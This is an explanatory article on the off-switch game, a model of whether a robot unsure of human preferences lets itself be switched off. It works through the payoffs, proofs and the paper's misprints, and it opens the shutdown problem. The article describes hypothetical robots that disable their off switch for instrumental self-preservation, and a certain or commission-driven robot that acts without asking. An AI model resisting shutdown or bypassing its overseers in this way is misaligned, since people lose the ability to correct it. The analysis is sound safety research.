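# The off-switch game: when a robot unsure of human preferences lets itself be switched off

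## The players, the moves and the payoffs

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a robot that must decide whether to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to examine whether a machine that pursues its objective as well as it can has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Researchers had previously argued over this question mostly in words. The robot in the model tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is, while the human knows and can press the switch if the robot lets her. One can then calculate whether the robot does better or worse by leaving the switch working.

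Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all then at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a preprint of the paper in November 2016. They presented a workshop version on 4 February 2017 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in San Francisco. The final version appeared that August in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Melbourne. They describe the game as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, their own earlier framework, in which a robot works to maximise a reward that only the human can observe and learns about it from what the human does.

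### Why a machine might resist

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The idea still reassures people. In *The Off Switch*, a set of slides on an early form of the game, Hadfield-Menell gives this view to a fictional sceptic named Sarah, who sees no need to worry about advanced AI because people can turn off any system that becomes a problem.

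Steve Omohundro had argued that a capable machine would try to stop people from switching it off. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) maintains that systems with harmless goals can still behave in harmful ways unless people design them carefully. The argument uses expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, where utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains the argument with a chess-playing robot. A sufficiently powerful system will come to choose the action with the highest expected utility, because any other way of choosing exposes it to losses with no benefit in return. The robot's utility depends on playing chess, which it can't do when it is off, so it will act to prevent people from turning it off. The literature calls self-preservation an instrumental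 goal because the robot stays on only as a means to playing chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this argument, but that very smart people still dispute it.

Stuart Russell made the same point in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), where he describes a robot whose sole task is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, since it cannot do its job once it is switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give his argument in the shorter form that people now repeat: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

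Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, for the contrary view. In a 2015 interview, which Business Insider reprinted as *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, LeCun said that AIs have no reason to have self-preservation instincts and will have destructive emotions only if people build them in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this to mean that a machine will resist shutdown only if someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself.

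The two sides disagree less than it seems. Omohundro and Russell do not assume an instinct for survival either, and Russell says outright that the trait is not innate. They claim that resistance follows from almost any goal that shutdown would frustrate, and LeCun's remark about instincts does not address that claim. But their argument also assumes that the robot takes its goal as settled. When a human reaches for the switch, the chess robot learns nothing about whether playing more chess is a good idea, and sees only an obstacle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop this assumption. Their robot aims to serve the human but is uncertain what serves her, so it can treat her hand on the switch as evidence about that.

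### The order of play

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma because both use a very simple model to represent many complicated situations. They suggest that the two players could even represent the human race and all AI systems combined. In the simplest reading, the players are one person and one robot, and there is one action the robot might take. U denotes the utility of that action to the human.

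1. U has some value, positive if the action would be good for the human and negative if it would be bad. The human knows this value. The robot does not, and has only a belief about it.
2. The robot moves first, and has three moves to choose from. It can act, which means carrying out the action without giving the human a say. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this, and any other way of bypassing her counts as the same move. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer: it tells the human what it would like to do and waits.
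3. If the robot has deferred, the human either presses the switch or lets the action go ahead. After either of the other two moves she has nothing left to decide.

In the original notation the three moves are a, s and w(a). The payoffs are these:

| The robot's move | The human presses the switch | The human lets the action go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

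The human's choice affects the outcome only in the bottom row, where the rules bind the robot to her decision. If she presses the switch, the robot goes off; if she does not, it takes the action it announced, "as promised" in the paper's words. The game excludes a robot that asks permission, is refused and proceeds anyway, as well as one that proposes a harmless action and then does something worse. The robot can bypass the human only by choosing to act at the start. The game therefore models whether a robot would hand over the decision, and assumes that it obeys afterwards.

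The human knows more about U than the robot does, even though she built or bought the robot and could presumably have told it what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she cannot write down her utility function correctly, as is usually the case when people give objectives to complex AI systems. She can tell the robot something about what she wants, but some uncertainty remains. In the game she only has to judge one proposed action, which is easier than stating in advance what she wants in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that the robot may also lack facts. Even if it knew her preferences perfectly, it could choose a course that she knows to be disastrous because she has information it lacks.

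### Why shutdown counts as 0

The zeros in the table are a choice of scale and don't imply that switching a robot off has no downside. Suppose that on another scale shutdown were worth 7 to the human and the action 11. Subtracting 7 from both makes shutdown worth 0 and the action 4. Every move in the game ends in either the action or shutdown, so the subtraction lowers the expected utility of all three moves by 7, and the best move stays the same. Shutdown can therefore be set to 0 "without loss of generality". U is then the utility of the action minus the utility of shutdown, and a negative U means that the human would be better off with the robot off. Hadfield-Menell's slides on the early form of the game gave the action and shutdown separate rewards, and the analysis used the difference between them.

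The table makes some simplifications that no change of scale would remove. Shutdown is worth the same whether the robot or the human brings it about. An action that the human approves after a delay is worth exactly as much as one the robot takes at once. Disabling the switch carries no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that one could add such a penalty, more options for the robot, a human who is unsure what the robot plans, or a second human, and they leave the effects to later work.

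### One payoff for both players

The robot's payoff is the human's utility, so each cell of the payoff table holds one number instead of the usual two, one per player. The robot has no interests of its own, such as finishing its task or staying on. Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the two players in such an "assistance game" share a goal but have different information. Economists study a similar pair in principal–agent models, where a company has to find wages that make an employee with his own interests act in the company's interest. In the off-switch game, the difficulty comes instead from the human's inability to specify in advance what she wants.

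Because the players share a payoff, they can conflict in only two ways. The robot may have false or incomplete beliefs about U, so that it would take an action that the human, who knows better, would stop. Or the human may err, by switching the robot off when its action is good or by allowing a bad one, which gives a robot that cares only about her utility some reason not to leave the decision to her.

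### Belief, gain and loss

The robot's belief is a list of the values U might have, with a probability for each. Suppose, for illustration, that a household robot proposes to throw out a pile of papers on a desk. If the papers are old drafts, throwing them out is worth 4 to the owner. If they are spare copies, it is worth 1, and if they include the only copy of her notes, it is worth −6. The owner knows which case is true, while the robot gives them probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent respectively.

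| What is in the pile | U | Robot's probability | Chance that the owner lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drafts | 4 | 50% | 90% |
| Spare copies | 1 | 25% | 60% |
| Her only notes | −6 | 25% | 20% |

The expected utility of acting, written E[U], is the mean of U under this belief, which is ½ × 4 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−6) = 0.75. Switching itself off gives the robot 0 for certain. If these were its only two moves, it would throw the papers out. Only the mean of its belief would matter, so a robot that was sure U is 0.75 would do the same.

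Evaluating the third move requires splitting the mean into two parts. The expected gain, G, is the average with the bad cases counted as 0, which here is half of 4 plus a quarter of 1, or 2.25. The expected loss, L, counts only the bad cases, as a positive number, which here is a quarter of 6, or 1.5. In symbols, G is the average of max(U, 0) and L is the average of max(−U, 0), where max means the larger of the two numbers in brackets. The mean is G − L, here 2.25 − 1.5 = 0.75. Two beliefs can have the same mean but very different values of G and L, and so differ in how much there is to gain by sorting the good cases from the bad.

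The human decides whether each action goes ahead, and the last column of the table shows how well she does this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define her policy, π(U), as the probability that she lets the action go ahead for each value of U. The owner in the example mostly decides correctly, but through carelessness she stops some useful tidying and loses her notes one time in five. Other policies can be better or worse. The important point for the model is that the human's decision can depend on U, whereas a lightning strike would disable the robot whatever it was about to do.

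The robot takes the human's policy as given, so it does not have to work out what she would do if she were trying to anticipate the robot. For the robot's choice, the game as first published therefore works like an ordinary decision problem with three options. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) raise the related objection that the original analysis is not fully game-theoretic, since it models the human as an irrational player.

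### The incentive to defer

The incentive to defer, written Δ (delta), is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better of the two other moves. If Δ is positive, the robot should defer. If it is negative, the robot should act or switch itself off, whichever is better. The preprint and the published version both describe Δ as the difference in value between "a and the next best option", which would make it the incentive to act. That wording is slightly wrong, because the preprint's formula clearly defines Δ as the incentive to defer.

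To obtain the formula, start with the value of deferring. For any given U, the human lets the action go ahead with probability π(U), which yields U, and otherwise presses the switch, which yields 0. Deferring is therefore worth π(U) × U in that case, and E[π(U)U] on average over the robot's belief. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of the two differences. (Ten minus the larger of 3 and 8 is 2, which is the smaller of 7 and 2.) Δ is therefore the smaller of two comparisons, deferring against acting and deferring against switching off. The second is simply E[π(U)U]. The first is E[π(U)U] − E[U], and collecting the terms turns it into E[−U(1 − π(U))]. With min for the smaller of two numbers, this gives the paper's first equation:

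Δ = min( E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U] ).

In the first term, 1 − π(U) is the probability that the human presses the switch, and −U is the value of a press, which is positive if the action was bad and negative if it was good. The term is therefore the harm that her presses avert minus the good that they block. The second term is the good done by the actions she lets through minus the harm they do. Hadfield-Menell's slides call the first term the incentive for corrigibility (a robot without it would disable the switch) and the second the incentive for functionality (a robot without it would shut itself down and be of no use). Since Δ is the smaller of the two terms, a positive Δ rules out both failures.

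For the papers on the desk, deferring is worth 1.8 from the drafts plus 0.15 from the spare copies, minus 0.3 from the notes, or 1.65 in all. That is 0.9 more than acting and 1.65 more than switching off. Δ is the smaller of these two differences, 0.9. The smaller difference is always the one between deferring and the better alternative, which is acting when the mean of U is positive, as it is here, and switching off when the mean is negative.

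The first term never exceeds L, because presses of the off switch can at best avert all of the expected loss and block nothing good. The second never exceeds G, because approvals can at best let through all of the expected gain. In the example these limits are 1.5 and 2.25, and each term falls 0.6 short because the owner is careless.

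## A rational human and a hotel booking: why deferring is never worse

The owner of the papers sometimes gives the wrong answer, which makes asking her less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first analyze a rational human, who makes no such mistakes and lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Their main result, Theorem 1, is that with such a human, a robot never does worse by deferring than by acting or switching itself off. It does strictly better by deferring if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

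### The hotel

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, illustrates the result with Robbie, a robot that works as Harriet's personal assistant. Robbie can book her into an expensive hotel but doesn't know whether she would find it worth the price. Its belief about U, the net value of the booking to Harriet, is uniform between −40 and 60, so every value in that range is equally likely and no value outside it is possible. The mean is 10.

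If Robbie could only book the hotel or not book it, it would book, because booking has an expected value of 10 and not booking has a value of 0. There would still be a 40 per cent chance that Harriet would be better off without the booking. Russell adds that if the value of booking ranged from −60 to 40, with a mean of −10, Robbie would not book.

Robbie can also defer, by explaining its plan and waiting for Harriet's answer. This helps because her answer depends on what the hotel is really worth to her, though Russell admits that the benefit is not obvious, since Robbie could book or not book without asking. Robbie expects a 60 per cent chance that she will approve, and in those cases U lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30. In the other 40 per cent, she presses the switch, which yields 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

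The expected gain, G, is this same 18. The expected loss, L, is 8, because the booking would be bad for Harriet in 40 per cent of cases and the average harm in those cases is 20. If Robbie acts, the expected value is the gain minus the loss, 18 − 8 = 10. If Robbie defers, the loss is removed and the expected value is 18. The incentive to defer, Δ, is therefore 18 − 10 = 8.

If the range is instead −60 to 40, G is 8 and L is 18. Deferring is then worth 8, switching off 0 and acting −10, so the incentive Δ is again 8. This time, Robbie gains by asking because it would otherwise pass up a hotel that Harriet might like.

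Robbie would also follow her decision even if it were free to ignore it. With the original range, if she approves, U must lie between 0 and 60, so Robbie now expects the booking to be worth 30. If she presses the off switch, U must lie between −40 and 0, so Robbie now expects a loss of 20 from booking. The rule that binds the robot to her decision is therefore hardly needed here.

### The proof, one value of U at a time

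The hotel figures are averages, but the advantage of deferring does not depend on averaging. We can see this by comparing what the three moves yield at a single fixed value of U when the human is rational.

| The robot's move | U below 0 | U exactly 0 | U above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | U, a loss | 0 | U, a gain |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | 0 | U, a gain |

If U is negative, the human presses the switch, so deferring yields 0, which is as good as switching off and better than acting. If U is positive, she lets the action go ahead, so deferring yields U, which is as good as acting and better than switching off. If U is 0, all three moves yield 0. Deferring therefore always yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. In game theory terms, it weakly dominates the other two moves, meaning that it is never worse than either and is better than each for some values of U.

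This comparison holds for each value of U separately, so it does not depend on the robot's probabilities. Robbie could be almost sure that Harriet will love the hotel, or badly wrong about her tastes, and it would still lose nothing by asking her. The robot also does not have to maximise expected utility. A very cautious robot that judged each move by its worst possible result would rate booking at −40 and the other two moves at 0, so deferring would still be no worse than either alternative.

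Averages come in when one asks how large the incentive is. Deferring yields max(U, 0) for each U, and the average of max(U, 0) under the robot's belief is G, by definition. Acting is worth the mean of U, which is G − L, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring thus beats acting by L and beats switching off by G. The incentive to defer is the smaller of these two margins:

Δ = min(G, L) ≥ 0.

It cannot be negative, because G and L are both averages of nonnegative numbers. This proves the first part of the theorem.

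The same result follows from the general formula for Δ, which takes the smaller of the net harm that the human's presses avert and the net good that her approvals bring. A rational human presses the switch in all the bad cases and no others, so her presses avert all of L and her approvals bring all of G. The careless owner of the papers fell short of these maximums by 0.6 each. If she were rational, deferring to her would be worth 2.25 instead of 1.65, and Δ would rise from 0.9 to 1.5.

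Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the result in a longer form, as their equation 3. With Pr for probability and a vertical bar for "given that", it amounts to this:

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) ) ≥ 0.

E[U | U > 0] is the average of U over the good cases alone. Multiplying it by the probability of a good case gives G, since all other cases count as 0 in the expected gain. The other product gives L in the same way. For the hotel, the products are 30 × 0.6 = 18 and 20 × 0.4 = 8, and the smaller of them is 8. (If the belief rules out good cases or bad cases altogether, the corresponding product counts as 0.)

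The preprint's equation for the loss contains a small slip, using Pr(U ≤ 0) in the product where its own proof uses Pr(U < 0). This makes no difference for the hotel, because under a uniform belief U has zero probability of being exactly 0. It can matter for other beliefs. Suppose U is 10 with probability ½, 0 with probability ¼ and −4 with probability ¼. Acting is then worth 4 and deferring 5, so Δ is 1, but the preprint's equation gives 4 × ½ = 2.

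Russell gives the same proof with integrals in an endnote. He writes P(u) for the robot's probability density, which plays the part of the list of probabilities when U can take any value in a range, and splits the value of acting at 0:

value of acting = ∫ P(u) u du over negative u + ∫ P(u) u du over positive u.

The value of deferring is the integral for the value of acting with its negative part replaced by 0, so deferring is never worse than acting. Russell's endnote makes only this comparison. Deferring is also never worse than switching off, which is worth 0, because the remaining part of the integral includes only positive values of u.

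### When deferring is strictly better

Theorem 1 also gives the condition under which Δ is above 0, so that deferring is the robot's only best move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues require the robot's belief to have "non-zero support" on both U > 0 and U < 0. In Neth's (2025) plainer version, the robot must give each of these two events a positive probability. His paper, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, is a philosophical critique of the result that retells the hotel story with a woman called Alice and an assistant called Rob.

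For a belief that lists a few separate values, such as the one about the papers, the proof is immediate. One good case with positive probability makes G positive, and one bad case with positive probability makes L positive, so the smaller of the two is also positive. For a belief spread over a continuous range, U can be positive but arbitrarily close to 0, so the proof also has to show that these small gains still add up to a positive G.

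The proof does this by finding a threshold. Suppose U > 0 has positive probability. Every positive value of U satisfies at least one of U > 1, U > ½, U > ⅓ and so on. These events cannot all have probability zero, or U > 0 would have probability zero too. So U exceeds some threshold t > 0 with positive probability p. In these cases alone the gain is more than t, so G is at least t × p and therefore positive. The same argument for negative values of U shows that L is positive. In the hotel example, U exceeds t = 30 with probability 0.3, so G is at least 9. Its true value is 18, but any positive lower bound is enough for the proof.

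The converse is also true. If the robot gives no probability to bad outcomes, L is 0, so Δ is 0 and acting is as good as deferring. If it gives no probability to good outcomes, G is 0, so Δ is again 0 and switching off is as good as deferring. Δ is therefore positive exactly when the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

This condition is narrower than being uncertain about what the human wants. If Robbie's belief about the hotel were uniform between 20 and 60, it would be unsure how much Harriet would enjoy her stay but sure that she would approve. Booking and deferring would both be worth 40, so asking her would gain nothing. In *Human Compatible*, Russell accurately states that Robbie prefers to let Harriet decide unless it is completely certain that it is about to do what she would do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later essay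 by Russell, makes the weaker claim that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a "non-negative incentive" to allow itself to be switched off. That is correct for every belief, including the one between 20 and 60, because a non-negative incentive can be zero.

When two moves tie for best, each is only weakly optimal. Deferring to a rational human is always at least weakly optimal, but this does not guarantee that a robot will defer. If it finds acting and deferring equally good, it may choose either, and acting can include disabling the switch. This does no harm if the robot's belief is right, because the human would have approved anyway. But suppose Robbie is sure that U lies between 20 and 60, while the hotel is actually worth −30 to Harriet. Asking her would prevent the mistake without losing anything, but Robbie sees no advantage in asking, and the theorem does not determine which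 option it will choose.

Even a small doubt about whether U is positive or negative breaks the tie in favor of deferring. In Neth's variant of the hotel story, U ranges from −10 to 90, and deferring is still slightly better than booking.

### Solving the game from the end

Theorem 1 gives the robot's best response to a fixed human policy. The usual test of whether both players' strategies fit together is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. Russell uses this idea in *Human Compatible* to solve another small game, in which Harriet shows Robbie how much she values paperclips and staples by choosing which to make.

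A strategy is a complete plan, so Harriet's must specify what she would do at the switch for every value of U, even if Robbie never gives her the chance to act. Wängberg and colleagues classify the off-switch game as a game of incomplete information. Since Robbie does not know U, it must pick one move for all the values it considers possible, whereas Harriet can choose differently for each.

Rational play by Harriet and deferring by Robbie form a Nash equilibrium, but there are others. Suppose Harriet plans to press the switch whatever Robbie proposes, and Robbie books the hotel without asking. If Robbie deferred instead, it would get 0, which is worse than the 10 it expects from booking. Harriet cannot gain by changing her plan, since Robbie never lets her use it. Neither player has a reason to change, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium of this kind exists whenever the mean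 of U is positive.

If the mean is negative, a different bad plan can have a similar effect. Suppose the range is −60 to 40 and Harriet would let everything go ahead. Deferring would then be worth −10, so Robbie switches itself off, and Harriet's plan is again never used. They get 0, although they could have had 8.

Harriet's plan to press the switch whatever happens works like a threat that would be irrational for her to carry out. If Robbie asks and the hotel is worth 50 to her, pressing the switch loses her 50 and gains her nothing. The plan still passes the Nash test because it only has to be a best response to what Robbie actually does, and in this equilibrium he doesn't ask.

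Game theorists exclude such threats by starting from the last decision and working backwards. Harriet moves last and knows U, so she does best to approve if U is positive and press the switch if it is negative. If U is exactly 0, both choices yield 0, and she approves, by the definition of a rational human. Robbie moves first and can work this out, so it compares 18 for deferring with 10 for booking and 0 for switching off, and defers. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best available from every point where that player might have to act, including points the game never reaches.

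For any value of U, the only possible payoffs are U and 0, so no pair of strategies can give the players more than max(U, 0). They always get this much when Robbie defers to a rational Harriet. Because they share one payoff, both lose 8 in expectation when Robbie books without asking.

For the same reason, Harriet would have no motive to threaten Robbie. A false expectation is a more natural route to the bad equilibrium. If Robbie believes that she presses the switch regardless of the proposal, it never asks and never finds out that she would have answered sensibly, so her rationality helps neither of them. The theorem predicts what the robot does only if the robot knows that the human is rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume this knowledge when they let the robot calculate with her actual policy.

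### What Harriet's answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". According to that theorem, someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson as forerunners.

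Neth sets the theorem out for a person who has to choose one of several actions and can first learn which of several possible facts is true. Write f for an action, e for a fact that the person might learn and p(e) for its probability. Then

Σ p(e) × max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f].

The right side is the value of choosing now, which is the expected utility of the action that currently looks best. The left side is the value of learning first. For each fact e, the person picks the action that looks best given e, and the sum weights each result by the probability of e.

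The proof relies on the fact that, whatever the person learns, they can still take the action that looked best beforehand. If they always took that action, they would do exactly as well on average as they expected to before learning anything. Choosing the best action after learning each fact must do at least as well on average, and it does better if some fact would change their choice.

The same idea applies to a robot that cannot defer but can learn U exactly before it either acts or switches itself off. It would act when U is positive and switch itself off when U is negative, for an average of G. Without learning U, it would average the larger of G − L and 0. Learning U therefore improves its average by the smaller of L and G, which is Δ. The incentive to defer to a rational human equals the value of learning U perfectly before deciding.

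Harriet's answer is much less than perfect information. Robbie learns from it only whether U is at least 0. A hotel worth 5 and a hotel worth 55 get the same approval. Yet this single yes or no is worth as much to the robot as the exact figure, because the choice between acting and switching off depends on nothing but the sign of U. Other facts about the hotel would be worth less, as one can calculate for a robot that learns each of the following before it chooses:

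| What Robbie learns before choosing | Expected utility | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Whether U is above 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Whether U is above 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Whether U is above 0 | 18 | 8 |
| The exact value of U | 18 | 8 |

Learning whether U is above 50 is worth nothing because it cannot change what Robbie does. If the answer is no, U lies between −40 and 50 with a mean of 5, so Robbie still books the hotel. Learning whether U is above 20 helps, because a no lowers the mean to −10 and Robbie then drops the booking. But the bookings it drops include those with U between 0 and 20, which Harriet would have liked a little, so this information is worth less than her own answer.

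The connection with information also explains why uncertainty about the human's preferences matters. With only two moves, as in the case of the papers, only the mean of the robot's belief matters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes the general point that one can average out uncertainty about the objective only when no further evidence about it can arrive. Harriet's choice whether to switch Robbie off provides such evidence. It makes deferring worth 18 to Robbie, whereas a robot sure that U is 10 would value deferring at 10, the same as booking.

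Unlike someone who learns a fact, a robot that defers gives up the right to decide. Deferring and learning lead to the same decision here only because a rational Harriet decides as Robbie would if it knew U. Neth objects that this no longer holds once her signals can mislead the robot. He also points out that Good's theorem assumes an agent who is certain to revise its probabilities correctly when the evidence comes in, and that under some decision rules an agent may prefer not to have free information. These last two points are less of a problem for the proof that takes each value of U separately, because in the published game the robot carries out Harriet's decision directly and does not have to revise its belief at all.

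### What each assumption contributes

The theorem defines a rational human as one who knows U and acts on what she knows. The robot's incentive to defer comes entirely from her knowledge. If Harriet had the same belief about the hotel as Robbie and could only go by its mean of 10, she would approve every time, deferring would be worth 10, and Δ would be 0. Because a rational human also acts on her knowledge without error, deferring never leads to a worse result than another move would have. If she can make mistakes, deferring may be worse for some values of U, and whether the robot should still defer depends on which move has the best average result.

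The theorem also requires that asking take Harriet no time or trouble and leave her preferences unchanged. Any such burden on her would reduce the 8 that Robbie expects to gain. Neth notes that a proposal might change what Alice wants, in which case U would have a different value after acting than after deferring.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief matches the distribution from which U is drawn, though Theorem 1 holds without this assumption. A robot with a mistaken belief may misjudge how much it gains by deferring, or think it gains nothing when it does gain something, but deferring to a rational human who knows U never leaves it worse off.

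Because the payoff is shared, a booking is good for Robbie exactly when it is good for Harriet. Suppose Robbie also earned a commission of 5 on each booking, on top of the shared payoff. For a hotel worth −3 to Harriet, Robbie would get 2 by booking and nothing by deferring, because she would refuse. So with even a small commission, deferring is no longer at least as good for every value of U. It would still be better on average. Booking at once would be worth 10 + 5 = 15 to Robbie, and deferring 18 + 0.6 × 5 = 21, since Harriet approves in 60 per cent of cases. A larger commission narrows the gap. At 20 both moves are worth 30, and above 20 Robbie would book without asking.

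## A robot that is certain, and a switch pressed at random

Robbie gains by deferring to Harriet because it does not know what the hotel is worth to her and because her answer depends on that value. If either condition fails, the gain disappears, even though the game's moves and payoffs stay the same.

### A robot that is certain of U

Suppose Robbie is certain that the booking is worth exactly 10 to Harriet. If she is rational, deferring is worth the same as booking, so Δ is 0. If she instead gives the wrong answer with probability ε, she will sometimes block this good booking, so deferring is worth only (1 − ε) × 10. If Robbie is certain that U is −10, her mistakes let a bad booking through with probability ε, so deferring is worth −10 × ε, while switching off is worth 0.

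In both cases Robbie loses 10 × ε by deferring. For a robot that is certain that U equals some value u,

Δ = −ε|u|,

where |u| is the size of u without its sign.

| Value Robbie is certain of | Harriet's error rate | Book | Switch off | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 5% | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 60 | 5% | 60 | 0 | 57 | −3 |
| −10 | 5% | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

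Even a very low error rate breaks the tie, and the expected loss from deferring grows with the size of u. If Harriet errs one time in a thousand, deferring lowers Robbie's expected payoff by 0.01 when u is 10 and by 10 when u is 10,000. A certain robot therefore acts without deferring to a fallible human if u is positive and switches itself off if u is negative.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not find this surprising. A robot that knows U exactly already knows what it should do, so if it thinks the human might choose badly, it should take steps to prevent that. This works if the robot is right about U, but a robot can be certain and wrong. Suppose Robbie is certain that the hotel is worth 10 to Harriet and believes that she errs 5 per cent of the time, but the hotel is actually worth −30 to her. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, cannot lower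 a probability of 1. If Harriet refused, Robbie would conclude that she had made a mistake. It expects to learn nothing from her answer, so it books without asking.

### Corollary 1 and a misprint

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the result for a certain robot as Corollary 1: if the robot's belief puts all its probability on a single value, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. To prove it, start with the general formula for Δ. With only one possible value of U there is nothing to average, so the formula becomes

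Δ = min( −u(1 − π(u)), uπ(u) ),

where π(u) is again the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. If u is positive, the first term is zero or negative and the second is zero or positive, so the first is the smaller. If u is negative, the second is the smaller. Hence

- Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) if u ≥ 0,
- Δ = uπ(u) if u < 0.

Neither expression can be positive. If u is positive, Δ is 0 only if the human is sure to approve, and if u is negative, only if she is sure to press the switch. A rational human always makes these choices. Any chance of the wrong choice makes Δ negative, so deferring is no longer optimal.

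Equation 4 of the preprint gives these two expressions but swaps their conditions, attaching the first to negative values and the second to the rest. The IJCAI version lists them in the same order. As printed, the equation makes Δ zero or positive for every human, however unreliable. For u = 10 and a 5 per cent error rate, it gives 9.5 instead of −0.5. The 9.5 is the advantage of deferring over switching off, but Δ should compare deferring with Robbie's best alternative, which is booking. According to the next sentence in both versions, Δ is non-negative only for a rational human, which fits the corrected equation but not the printed one.

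The corollary also needs a narrower reading of "rational", because the formula depends only on how the human behaves at the value u. Suppose Harriet approves every hotel, including terrible ones. She is not rational, but if Robbie is certain that this hotel is worth 10, it expects her to approve it, so deferring is worth as much as booking. If u is exactly 0, all three moves are worth 0 whatever her policy. Deferring is therefore optimal for a robot that is certain of u exactly when u is 0 or the human is sure to choose correctly at u.

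### A switch pressed by lightning

Now suppose that Robbie is uncertain again, with U uniform between −40 and 60. If Robbie defers, the booking goes through with probability p, regardless of U. With probability 1 − p, something unrelated to the hotel, such as lightning, cuts Robbie's power.

Deferring is then worth p × E[U]. If the mean is positive, this is less than the value of acting, unless p is 1. If the mean is negative, it is less than the 0 from switching off, unless p is 0. Deferring can therefore tie with the better of the other two moves but never beat it. For the hotel, with p at one half, deferring is worth 5 and booking is worth 10, so Δ is −5. Lightning spares Harriet half of the expected loss of 8 but takes away half of the expected gain of 18. Robbie would give up as much as 5 for protection against lightning.

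Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this case to explain why it is crucial that the human in their model chooses according to what each option is worth to her. If a designer treats her as part of the environment, with a fixed probability of pressing the switch, the robot has no more reason to leave the switch working than to risk being struck by lightning. However, a switch-off can depend on U without a person making the decision. If Harriet's bank blocked exactly the bookings she would regret, Robbie would have the same incentive to leave the block in place as it has to ask her. If Harriet instead cut the power at eleven every night, whatever Robbie was doing, Robbie would have no more reason to allow it than to allow a lightning strike.

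One can measure how much of the value of deferring comes from this dependence. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. Write p̄ for the average probability that the human approves. The value of deferring is then

E[π(U)U] = p̄ × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U).

The first part is what deferring would be worth if Harriet approved at random but at the same overall rate. A rational Harriet approves 60 per cent of the time, so for the hotel this part is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring to her is worth 18, so the covariance, which is the benefit of her approving the right bookings, is 12. Random approvals at her rate would be worth 4 less to Robbie than booking at once, so Δ is 12 − 4 = 8.

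The covariance is zero if either quantity is constant. U is constant if the robot is certain of its value, and the probability of being switched off is constant if lightning triggers the switch at random. Δ can be positive only if the covariance is positive, so the robot must be uncertain about U and the human must tend to approve better actions more often.

### When a robot can replace its uncertainty with an average

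In the lightning case, Robbie's uncertainty has no effect on its choice. If we replaced its whole belief with the single number 10, booking would still be worth 10, switching off 0 and deferring 5. The same holds in a Markov decision process, the standard AI model of an agent that acts over many steps and collects a reward at each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such an agent behaves exactly the same way if it ignores uncertainty about its reward function and uses the average of the candidate functions. This is because a plan's expected total is a sum of rewards, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

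This shortcut fails once the agent can learn more about its reward, as Robbie can from a rational Harriet's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that if an agent does not treat a press of the off switch as a sign that its own estimate is wrong, it will probably have an incentive either to preserve itself or to switch itself off.

### The shutdown problem

Earlier work tried to make an agent accept shutdown without making it uncertain about its goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have incentives to resist. They study shutdown as the simplest form of correction.

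In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is a first attempt at stating their goals and may be wrong. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues look for a way to combine the two so that the agent

1. shuts down if the programmers press the button;
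2. has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it;
3. has no incentive to press it or cause them to press it;
4. builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
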